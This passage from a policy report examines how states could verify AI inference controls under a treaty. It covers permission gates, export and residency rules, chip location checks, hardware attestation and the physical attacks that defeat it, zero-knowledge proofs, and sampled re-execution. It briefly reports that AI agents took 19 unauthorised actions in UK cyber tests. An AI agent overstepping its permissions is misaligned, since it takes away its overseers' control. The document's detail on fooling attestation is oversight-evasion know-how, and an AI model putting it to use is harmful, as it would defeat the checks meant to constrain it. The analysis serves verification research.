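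These ratings are largely one person's judgement. Ansari confirmed by keyword search that each feature appeared in the providers' documentation, but did not read every document in full. Amazon's entries come from a single user guide of about 4,800 pages. The study does not measure how often the controls stop an attack.

A second rater, an engineer with no previous part in the project, independently judged the readiness of seven mechanisms. The two agreed on five, or 71.4 percent. Given how often each of them used each rating, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 38.8 percent. Cohen's kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

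(0.714 − 0.388) / (1 − 0.388) = 0.53.

This counts as moderate agreement by convention. A weighted version, which Ansari had chosen in advance, penalises small disagreements less and gives 0.74, which counts as "substantial". Because there are only seven mechanisms, changing one rating could move the weighted figure by about 0.13.

Nobody re-rated the adversary grid, and parts of it look odd. Attestation is rated partial against a weak deployer but adequate against a medium one, although a stronger adversary should be able to do anything a weaker one can. Capability reports are rated adequate against even the strongest fine-tuner, but Ansari acknowledges that such a person could skip the test or submit a different model. The result for state-level deployers is more reliable than the individual ratings because it depends mostly on whether a state can do without the platform.

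### Running the model somewhere else

A state needs the model's weights and enough chips to run the model without the provider's platform. It might get the weights from a company in its own territory, steal them or download an open-weight model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights is attractive in that situation because it would let other organisations run the model on their own machines and modify it. Anyone who runs a model this way controls the model, the software around it and the machine, so the provider can't enforce any controls on them.

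The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best public proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December by finding the day a public proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months.

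For hacking, the gap between open-weight and closed models appears to be somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* examined another leading Chinese model, GLM-5.3, in October. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's, released in June, on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest test.

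These comparisons may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public with private benchmarks and found that the public ones might understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Raschka's index, the three-month gap would be about six months. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, also found the original Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models. However, a government with its own leading developer does not have to wait for anyone to publish weights.

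For the safety standard, the lag is roughly how long providers' filters can keep a new ability from people who depend on open-weight models. A lag of half a year could be valuable if laboratories used the time to repair software or prepare vaccines. States could try to extend the lag by agreeing not to publish the weights of their most capable models. But that would be an ordinary written promise, and a single breach would be permanent because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

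Inference can also run outside a platform, spread across many machines. Networks such as Petals divide a model among computers that belong to different people, possibly in several countries, and each computer does only part of the calculation for a request. A licence condition or regional rule is hard to apply when no single machine runs the whole model. Ansari notes that such a network at least has an identity that a regulator might monitor, whereas a model on someone's own machine may have no connection to any supervisor. The chip is then the only place left for a technical control.

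A limit on computing also loosens with time. According to Ansari, the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year, and the cost of getting that ability from inference is falling even faster. A customer that complied with the export condition by staying below 12 million units would therefore receive more capable AI every year.

### Using a treaty to mandate controls at home

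Ansari also asks which mechanisms would be useful under four arrangements: regulation by one country, agreements between states, voluntary industry rules and conditions set by cloud platforms. Ten mechanisms are central for cloud platforms, which can act on every request they carry. Seven are central for national regulators, and only one, exposing models' chains of thought, is central for voluntary rules.

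Five constraints suit agreements between states: attestation, signed records, capability reports, comparing records of cross-border requests, and coordinating geographic restrictions. The first three become more useful when states set up a certification authority that they all recognise. Filters, rate limits, access control and suspension play a supporting part, because an agreement can harmonise them while national authorities enforce them.

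Policy-as-code gates and sandboxes are "irrelevant" in this scheme because, Ansari argues, the technical configuration of each deployment "is not something a treaty meaningfully actuates". Diplomats cannot decide which tools a hospital's agent may call on a given day, and would not want to renegotiate the list whenever the hospital bought new software. If this objection were decisive, it would also count against a treaty with a small core of coded clauses, because gates would apply those clauses.

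Instead of configuring gates itself, a treaty can oblige each state to make them compulsory at home, much as MIRI's draft would require each party to "prohibit and prevent" forbidden training. A and B could agree that every provider of AI agents in their territory must run a gate containing the shared clauses, and leave the rest of the configuration to the hospital and its national regulator. This is consistent with Ansari's ratings, in which gates are a supporting mechanism for national regulators and a central one for cloud platforms.

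International rules against money laundering already work in a similar way. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards, governments adopt them in national law, and banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Ansari considers this the closest existing model for governing inference. The system took about thirty years to develop, covers more than 200 jurisdictions and relies on countries evaluating one another. Officials also change its reporting thresholds as they learn from experience, and a treaty on AI would need to allow similar changes.

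This is a good answer to the claim that treaties cannot use policy-as-code, but it gives A less assurance about B's government. A would still rely on traditional promises that B will pass the law, inspect its providers and punish those that switch their gates off. The rule would constrain a private hospital in B, but it would constrain B's intelligence service only if B chose to enforce it against itself.

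### Refusing when permission cannot be verified

When a gate cannot check whether an action is allowed, for instance because it has lost contact with the server that holds the permissions, it can either block the action or allow and record it. Das (2026) argues in *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws*, the proposal mentioned earlier, that the gate should block the action if a mistake could cause physical harm or threaten national security. Although the proposal is formatted like an Internet standard, it is an individual's draft and expires in March 2027.

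Its design separates the power to choose an action from the power to carry it out. Suppose an agent at a waterworks decides to open a valve:

1. The agent describes the exact action, including which valve it wants to open. It has no means of sending the command itself.
2. A protected program compares the description with the current constraints, such as which valves the agent may operate and whether a person must approve.
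3. If the action passes, the program issues an authorisation for that action alone.
4. A separate check at the valve verifies the authorisation again immediately before the valve moves.

If the authorisation is missing, out of date, revoked or unverifiable, the valve stays as it is. The constraints come from outside the system, so Korean and European regulators could supply different ones for the same machinery, and treaty parties could supply a shared set. Das leaves them to decide what the law requires.

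The case for refusing by default is strong when someone wants to break the rule. If the waterworks allowed every action it could not check, an attacker would only have to cut the connection to the permissions server. But refusing by default also means that a failure of the checking system stops legitimate work. A server available 99.9 percent of the time would still block actions for almost nine hours a year. If A and B each had to approve through a separate server, the total could approach eighteen hours.

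Refusal can also be dangerous, for example if the valve has to open to relieve pressure. The draft allows the constraints to specify a safe state, but engineers would have to work out in advance what is safe in each situation. Das accepts that the burden would be disproportionate for general-purpose or low-risk AI, and proposes the design for defence, infrastructure, space systems and similar uses. The same principle can disrupt a general-purpose service, as when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for 18 days when it could not verify its users' nationality.

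The draft also requires that no uncontrolled path lead to the same effect, which is premise 2 applied to a single valve. An engineer can meet this requirement inside a waterworks, but if B's government owns the waterworks, it can install a second control line, just as it can run a second model on its own servers.

A can, however, put checks on equipment it owns. If A's power grid accepts only commands with an authorisation that A's own system has verified, B would have to break into the grid, whichever model it runs and whatever it has removed from that model. Such a check can withstand a state-level deployer better than any control at B's end, and A can install it without B's consent or a treaty. It cannot constrain inference whose effects stay inside B, such as the design of a weapon.

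## Rules about place: data residency and export controls

Governments already rely on software to help enforce data residency rules and export controls across borders. Both depend on location, which software can establish more easily than a user's intent.

### One record in a regional cloud

Suppose a hospital in A sends a labelled patient record to a model on a commercial cloud and has set the service to A's region.

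1. The request arrives at a network address that belongs to the region. The platform looks for a data centre with free capacity, and the hospital's setting limits how far away it may look.
2. A server decrypts the record, and the model reads it and writes a summary.
3. The service may store both texts, for example so that a doctor can return to the conversation.
4. The platform logs the account, the time, the model and the region. It may also keep a copy of the text so that staff can investigate abuse.
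5. Encryption keys protect the stored copies. The provider usually manages the keys, but a hospital can arrange to manage its own.

A regional setting may control where data is stored but not where it is processed. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud describes three kinds of deployment. A regional deployment processes requests in one region, a "data zone" deployment keeps them within the United States or within the EU, and a global deployment may process them wherever Microsoft runs the model. All three store data in the geography the customer chose. A hospital that checked only the storage location could therefore pick the global deployment and send its records abroad for processing. Amazon's Bedrock service also distinguishes global from geographic routing, and Google warns users of its global endpoint that they cannot control or know which region will process a request.

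If A were France, the EU data zone would satisfy a rule that records stay in the EU, but it would breach the hospital clause whenever the platform used a data centre in Sweden. Providers like wide zones because wide zones let them move work to idle chips. Narrow zones tend to offer fewer models or cost more. In February 2026, Anthropic began letting customers confine inference to the United States for an extra 10 percent.

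The customer gets a contractual promise and a log to support it. Amazon's log can include the region that processed a request, but the provider's own software writes that entry, and it does not identify the chip that ran the request. A hospital can usually accept this log, because a provider caught falsifying its logs would lose customers, and outside auditors inspect its data centres. A's government would have less reason to accept it if B's government owned the provider.

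Data can also leave A while the server stays there. If an engineer in another country opens the record to fix a fault, EU data protection authorities treat this as a transfer abroad. A program that compares the record's label with the machine's location would not detect this transfer.

### Foreign law and local servers

A provider can keep a record in one country and still have to give it to another country's government. In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Congress settled it in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" even if it is outside the United States. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, and the provider can challenge it in court.

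The Act depends on who controls the data, whereas a residency rule depends on where the data is, so data stored in France can still be legally exposed to American demands. Anton Carniaux, the head of legal affairs at Microsoft France, acknowledged this under oath in June 2025 before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. He said he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent, but added that this had never happened.

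EU law partly conflicts with the CLOUD Act. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court order alone does not justify sending personal data abroad. The order must rest on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, or the transfer must have another basis in the regulation. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also requires cloud providers to guard non-personal data in the EU against unlawful access by foreign governments. American law could therefore require a provider with an American parent to hand over data that EU law forbids it to release.

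However, the EU claims a similar reach for its own investigators. Under its e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from August 2026, authorities in one member state can order a provider that offers services in the EU to produce data regardless of where the provider stores it. Under European law, a server's location therefore no longer determines who may demand its contents. When buying cloud services, the European Commission likewise uses its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 to score providers on their exposure to foreign law and foreign control as well as on where they keep data.

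Encryption helps protect stored data. If the hospital alone holds the key, a provider that receives an American order can hand over only scrambled text. Inference is harder to protect because the server must hold the record unscrambled while an ordinary model processes it. Specialised hardware can hide the text from the provider during that time, but someone then has to verify the hardware.

States have also dealt with the conflict by written agreement. The CLOUD Act lets the United States make agreements in which each country removes legal obstacles that keep companies from answering certain orders from the other. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024. Changing the routing software could not have achieved this, because the conflict was over whose orders a company should obey.

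A hospital clause would need a similar provision. A could bar companies with a parent in B from handling its records, which would protect the records from B's courts but exclude many of the best AI services. Or A and B could agree on when B's investigators may ask for a record, and use the software only to control where the model runs.

### Chips, weights and rented computing

Export controls can restrict chips, model weights, or remote access to chips in another country, and software has different information about each.

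| Subject of the control | What software can establish | What it may miss | US federal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it | The most advanced chips barred from China; some others licensed case by case |
| Model weights | Who downloads a file from its developer | Every later copy | General export classification removed in November |
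| Remote access | How much computing an account rents | The account's real owner and its rentals elsewhere | Licence required above a threshold |

Chips are the easiest to control because they are physical objects that few companies can make. The US still lets exporters apply for licences to sell the H200 chip to China, which is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The licences now have little practical effect. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 under them but earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

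The November 2026 rule also requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that chips will be diverted elsewhere (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. The rule can therefore treat two data centres in the same Malaysian town differently depending on who owns them.

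Weights are much harder to control. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Each copy works as well as the original and need not send any signal to the developer. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as part of its "AI Diffusion Rule". The government never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster notes that the rescission also removed the classification for weights.

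The government can still act against particular models, as it did in its June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order could work because Anthropic or its partners controlled the servers the models ran on.

### The limit on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent technology in Malaysia that it could not buy for use at home. Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer called this "renting what they can't buy" when he and Republican John Moolenaar introduced a modest bill on the subject. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

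The November rule goes further, but it does so by regulating the chips. Its limit of 12 million units also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is in a listed country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a data centre's owner or operator, not only the exporter, needs a licence if the centre starts to exceed the limit after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already over the limit have from 19 November until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

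A data centre operator can meter each customer's use automatically, but the rule also requires the operator to investigate who owns each customer, directly or indirectly. Software cannot do this alone if a company has hidden its owners.

The way the rule counts leaves another gap. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" centres that share resources and work as one. Suppose a Chinese company rents 11 million units from each of three unrelated operators. It now has 33 million units, or about 1,570 chips at 21,000 units each, but on this reading none of the operators has crossed the limit. Morrison Foerster also advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves these customers. A shared register of rentals would close the gap, but it would reveal a great deal about each company's business to competitors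 or governments.

Congress may give the control a firmer legal basis. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the annual defence bill would similarly make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, and would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The text was released on 8 December, and the House had not yet voted on the bill.

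### How signal delay locates a chip

A rule about where chips may be used is easier to enforce if their location can be verified. Satellite positioning works poorly inside a data centre, where the signal is weak and the owner could fake it. The main alternative relies on the fact that no message travels faster than light.

A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result, and the server measures the time t between sending and receiving. Because the number is new each time, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance. If signals travel at speed v, the distance d to the chip satisfies

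d ≤ v × t / 2.

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum, so a round trip of one millisecond places the chip within 300,000 × 0.001 / 2 = 150 kilometres. The distance is divided by two because the message travels both ways. In optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the same delay gives about 100 kilometres. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, because someone trying to cheat might send the message by radio.

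The response time gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Indirect cable routes, network queues and the time the chip needs to sign all make it seem farther away than it is. Half a millisecond of unexplained delay adds about 50 kilometres to the estimate in fibre. A slow reply may therefore mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy, but a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because its owner can add delay but cannot reduce the time light needs to travel. Using several servers narrows the chip's possible location to the area within the maximum distance from each one.

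Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur checks the location of a chip that should be in Malaysia. The nearest Chinese territory is at least 1,800 kilometres away, so a round trip to China would take at least 12 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, and 18 in fibre. If the chip's answer arrives in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 450 kilometres and cannot be in China. But Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also within 450 kilometres, so the test alone does not show that the chip is in Malaysia.

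Location verification can be accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research group, reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so a server would have to be close to the chip. That accuracy is more than enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it might not settle a residency dispute about a data centre ten kilometres inside A's border.

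The test locates the key, so it locates the chip only if the two are together. If someone extracted the key and installed it in a small device in Kuala Lumpur, the device would answer correctly while the chip worked elsewhere. The method's strength therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key.

Location checks could supply some of the evidence missing from a cloud provider's regional logs. They would show where a particular chip was, but anyone checking compliance would still need proof that this chip had processed the patient's record.

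### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, software called Fleet Intelligence, which monitors the health of chips, checks their integrity cryptographically and verifies their location. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it estimates location from data about the server and from communication delays. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, but it gave no start date.

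Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that the products are where they should be, which is sensible because a smuggler has no reason to run the software. A chip that stops reporting is suspicious, but its owner may only have lost a network connection or switched it off for repairs.

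Fleet Intelligence can show Nvidia that a chip appears to be in the wrong country, but Nvidia or the American government then has to decide what to do. A runtime constraint would automatically stop the chip from working, which raises the much more sensitive question of who could switch off another country's computers.

Since May 2025, Congress has debated the Chip Security Act, which would make chip tracking compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia was apparently more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, as saying that Nvidia's representatives said in technical discussions that of course they could do it.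 Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account more believable.

Companies that supported the bill also had a commercial interest. Three that wrote to Congress in favour of it, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, develop location technology, according to *Several US Cybersecurity Companies Support a Bill to Prevent AI Chip Smuggling* (2026, in Chinese), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report.

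The bill may not lead to much software. The version a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department a choice of methods, including location signals and periodic inspections or inventories, and one method could be enough. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections need to be random or come at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. The committee's text also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and limited the requirement to techniques that were feasible when the law took effect.

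The defence bill now includes chip tracking. If it becomes law, officials will still have to choose between a system that checks chips continually and one that relies mainly on people counting them.

### Smuggling and false identities

American prosecutors and regulators have found enough cases to show that people evade written export controls. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending American servers and advanced AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik. Faisal reports that in December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The charges and Huang's statement don't show how many chips reached China, and the cases investigators discover may not be typical.

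The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. A location check could expose any diversion but would not flag the rentals, because those chips were where they were supposed to be.

The case also shows how slow enforcement by officials can be. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singapore's police. The criminal investigation was still under way in November 2026. By then the Treasury secretary was complaining that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company, and President Trump suggested that the delay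 might have been meant to avoid a "blow up" with China.

An automatic control would have applied regardless of diplomatic timing. That is an advantage if the aim is to stop every forbidden shipment or rental. But a government trying to preserve a truce might see the loss of discretion as a drawback, as might a government that had joined a runtime-enforced agreement.

AI companies have had comparable trouble with their own country restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies more than half owned by entities in unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. The simplest technical check looks up the user's Internet address in a database of locations. It stops people who make no effort to hide their location, but others can reach the service through a computer in another country or buy access from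 a reseller.

Such evasion can happen on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The companies could use the answers to train their own models. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which might not look unusual for a business customer. The accounts had passed the country check, and Anthropic found them by examining patterns across many accounts.

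Stricter identity checks would catch more of these accounts but also burden lawful customers. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a computer supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". Part of the burden of a control falls on countries whose companies have done nothing wrong, which affects whether those countries would willingly adopt it.

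### Controls without an agreement

These controls are good evidence that software can confine requests to a region, count rented computing and check whether a chip is roughly where it should be. They are much weaker evidence that rival states would consent to such software, because almost all of the controls come from one state's laws or one company's terms. For example, China did not negotiate the limit of 12 million units, and Malaysia did not choose to be on the list of risky destinations.

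The United States uses its influence over other countries in place of their consent. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. The defence bill would put similar pressure on allies that produce chipmaking machines. According to Faisal, one of its measures would give partners such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their export controls with American ones. Even where software detects a breach by a company, the United States threatens the company's government with ordinary sanctions.

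Some governments cooperate by choice. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relays a report that nine governments have agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. But cooperating against a common rival is easier than accepting limits that the rival can verify.

Customers also accept tracking because it may help them get chips. Rudometkin said his company would install Fleet Intelligence if doing so would help his customers get approval for chips. Nvidia can set that condition because customers want its products and have few good substitutes. Neither the United States nor China could impose it on chips the other country makes for itself.

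## Proving to another state that the constraint is running

Suppose that A and B have adopted the ban on help with biological weapons. B's government runs a data centre that serves an agreed model to researchers in both countries, and an agreed filter checks every answer. Under premise 3, A must be able to confirm this without taking B's word for it. B has to prove three claims:

- The model claim: a given answer came from the agreed model.
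- The constraint claim: the agreed filter was active when the model produced the answer.
- The completeness claim: B ran no covered inference anywhere else.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo gives a similar example of a model claim, namely that a data centre is serving a specific model that has passed certain tests. Amodo builds verification tools and has asked companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim.

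Evidence from B's machines can support the model claim and the constraint claim but not the completeness claim. Even if every proof B hands over is true, B could be running a second copy of the model elsewhere without the filter.

### Attestation from protected hardware

A trusted execution environment encrypts a program's memory with keys that the machine's operator does not have. It can also attest, or sign a statement about, the software inside it. In B's data centre this would work roughly as follows:

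1. B loads the serving software into the protected environment. The processor computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. The AI chip produces a similar report on its own firmware and settings.
3. A sends a new random number. The hardware signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key, whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer.
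4. A checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one that both states approved.

To support the model claim, the software must check the fingerprint of the model's weights when it loads them, but A does not need to see the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a November 2024 review by two MIRI researchers, suggests testing a model inside such an environment and later confirming that the same code and weights are in use. To support the constraint claim, the software must contain the filter and pass every request through it. A's engineers would have to read the code to be sure of that, because attestation shows which program B loaded but not whether the program works.

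The signed statement also describes the machine only as it was when the software started, so it doesn't cover any particular answer. Linking an answer to the machine would require a separate certificate covering the prompt, the weights, the answer and the state of the hardware. Ansari found research designs for such certificates but no product.

The protection uses little computing power. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with the protection on and off, on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. For a model with 229 billion parameters, the protection reduced output by about 1.5 percent on four chips and 3 percent on eight. Training lost 10 to 13 percent, because the chips exchange much more data during training, which the hardware has to encrypt. Poorly configured software lost 30 to 40 percent,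 much of it from encrypting the commands that the processor sends to the AI chip. Each command took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, and sending commands in large bundles removed most of the delay.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company, but they describe their set-up in detail and say that Nvidia reports a similar result. They did not measure how long attestation takes or the overhead of running one model across several servers. Their figures still make part of Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), out of date. It noted in April that the protection did not yet work across several AI chips.

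None of the four providers in Ansari's survey offers attested inference through its ordinary service. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, because the hardware is already on sale.

### When the attacker owns the machine

The benchmark relied on the assumption that the hardware was secure. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that defeat that security, all requiring physical access to the server.

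Battering RAM is an attack that needs about $50 of equipment. According to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*, it affects two widely used protected environments, Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, on machines with older DDR4 memory. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of them work, said the attack needs only limited access to a server's motherboard.

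SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap attack costs less than $1,000 and affects SGX on the same type of memory. The attack extracts the machine's attestation key, the secret that makes the signed statements believable.

TEE.fail, an attack that also costs under $1,000, works on newer machines with DDR5 memory. It defeats SEV-SNP and Intel's newer environment, TDX. Nvidia's protection for AI chips relies on these environments, so an attacker can also run AI workloads that appear protected but are not, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

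Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation. For Battering RAM, Intel recommended a memory-integrity feature on its newer processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the Xeon 6, which Asad and Grunseid's server used, among the affected processors. The protection that they measured at low overhead therefore works against hackers and dishonest administrators, but not against an owner who opens the case.

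This trade-off is reasonable for a commercial cloud. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that chipmakers gave up resistance to physical attack in return for speed, so a customer has to trust the chipmaker and also trust the cloud company to guard the building. Intel (2025) advises anyone who relies on attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected. A bank can trust Google or Microsoft with physical security because neither company gains from breaking into its own servers.

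B's government might gain a great deal from such an attack. It owns the building, pays the guards and can take its time dismantling a server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which an intruder would have to obtain but B already has. With a stolen key, B could sign statements that a filter was running when it was not, and A could not tell them from honest ones. Before these attacks, the MIRI review warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

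Research designs often leave the problem out. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses TDX and Nvidia's H100 chips to attest properties of AI models, assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically. A could make attestation useful again by stationing its own inspectors beside the servers or watching them with tamper-proof cameras, but states often refuse that kind of physical access because of what it reveals.

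### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets B show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. A would not have to trust B's hardware at all. For an AI model, the procedure has three steps:

1. B publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a kind of fingerprint that fixes them without disclosing them.
2. The model answers a prompt. B's software expresses the whole calculation as a very large set of equations and produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy them.
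3. A checks the proof, which takes far less work than creating it.

This can prove the model claim. If B includes the filter in the equations, the same proof can show that the filter approved the answer. The proof need not reveal the prompt or the weights, and stealing a key from a processor would not help B cheat. Lawfare presents privacy-preserving computation as a way for the United States and China to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty while keeping their secrets.

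Researchers have demonstrated such proofs on small models, but Ansari finds that for the most capable models, the delay and computing required are orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. To reduce both, researchers are trying to prove only selected parts of a calculation or to combine proofs with protected hardware, though the second approach again requires some of the trust in hardware that the proofs were meant to remove.

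B could also prove only a sample of its answers. Suppose proving an answer takes 10,000 times as much computation as producing it. Proving one answer in a million would then add 1 percent to the service's total computation. B would have to commit to all its answers before A chose which ones to test. Otherwise, B could prepare honest proofs for the chosen answers and cheat on the rest.

### Running a sample of the answers again

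The simplest way to check a calculation is to repeat it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes re-running part of a data centre's declared work in a second facility that both states trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out a version that would work for inference:

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables copy the traffic, so A does not have to rely on logs that B wrote.
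2. B commits to the records by publishing their fingerprints, and can no longer change them unnoticed.
3. A picks records at random.
4. A sealed facility with no outside connection runs the chosen prompts through the agreed model and filter, and compares the results with the records. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The records must include the random choices used to generate each answer, since the same prompt can otherwise produce different answers. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the checkers have to tolerate small discrepancies without letting B substitute a similar model.

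How much A must re-run depends on how often B cheats. If a share f of the records is false and A checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is approximately

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If B uses the wrong model for 1 percent of its answers, checking 300 records gives A a 95 percent chance of discovering it. If B instead turns off the filter for only ten answers in a billion, re-running a million records gives A only a 1 percent chance of finding one of the ten. A would have to re-run about a quarter of the billion to reach 95 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a wholesale breach, such as running a different model all day, than a few dangerous answers. A could instead run just the filter over every record, which would take less computation if the filter was much smaller than the model.

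A small sample takes little computing. The facility is the difficult part, because the prompts and the model's weights have to enter it. B must be confident that A cannot copy them, and A must be confident that B has not rigged the machines. The MIRI review calls mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a similar arrangement, with specialised verification hardware in each data centre and a jointly verified facility to process what the hardware records.

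If B removed a cable device or added a cable without one, the records would be incomplete, so people would still have to inspect the wiring. But they would not have to trust the keys inside the processors.

### Signed records of tool calls

A may care more about an AI agent's actions than its answers. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites 19 unauthorised actions that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in controlled cyber tests of agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Checking each agent's final answer might not have revealed these actions.

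Anthropic and Google already sign part of the relevant record. When one of Anthropic's models reasons before using a tool, Anthropic attaches a signature to the reasoning. After the customer's software runs the tool and sends the conversation back, Anthropic can check that the reasoning is unaltered. Google signs tool calls, and one of its models returns an error if a required signature is missing.

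These signatures let a provider recognise its own records but do not let outsiders verify those records. Ansari estimates that a regulator could get other providers to adopt the existing signatures within 6 to 12 months. A version that foreign governments could check would need an agreed format and a public way to identify each signing key.

Signing takes almost no computing compared with running a model. But the record may reveal a lot, because it includes the instructions the agent gave the tool. If the tool orders DNA, the record might show what a company is developing.

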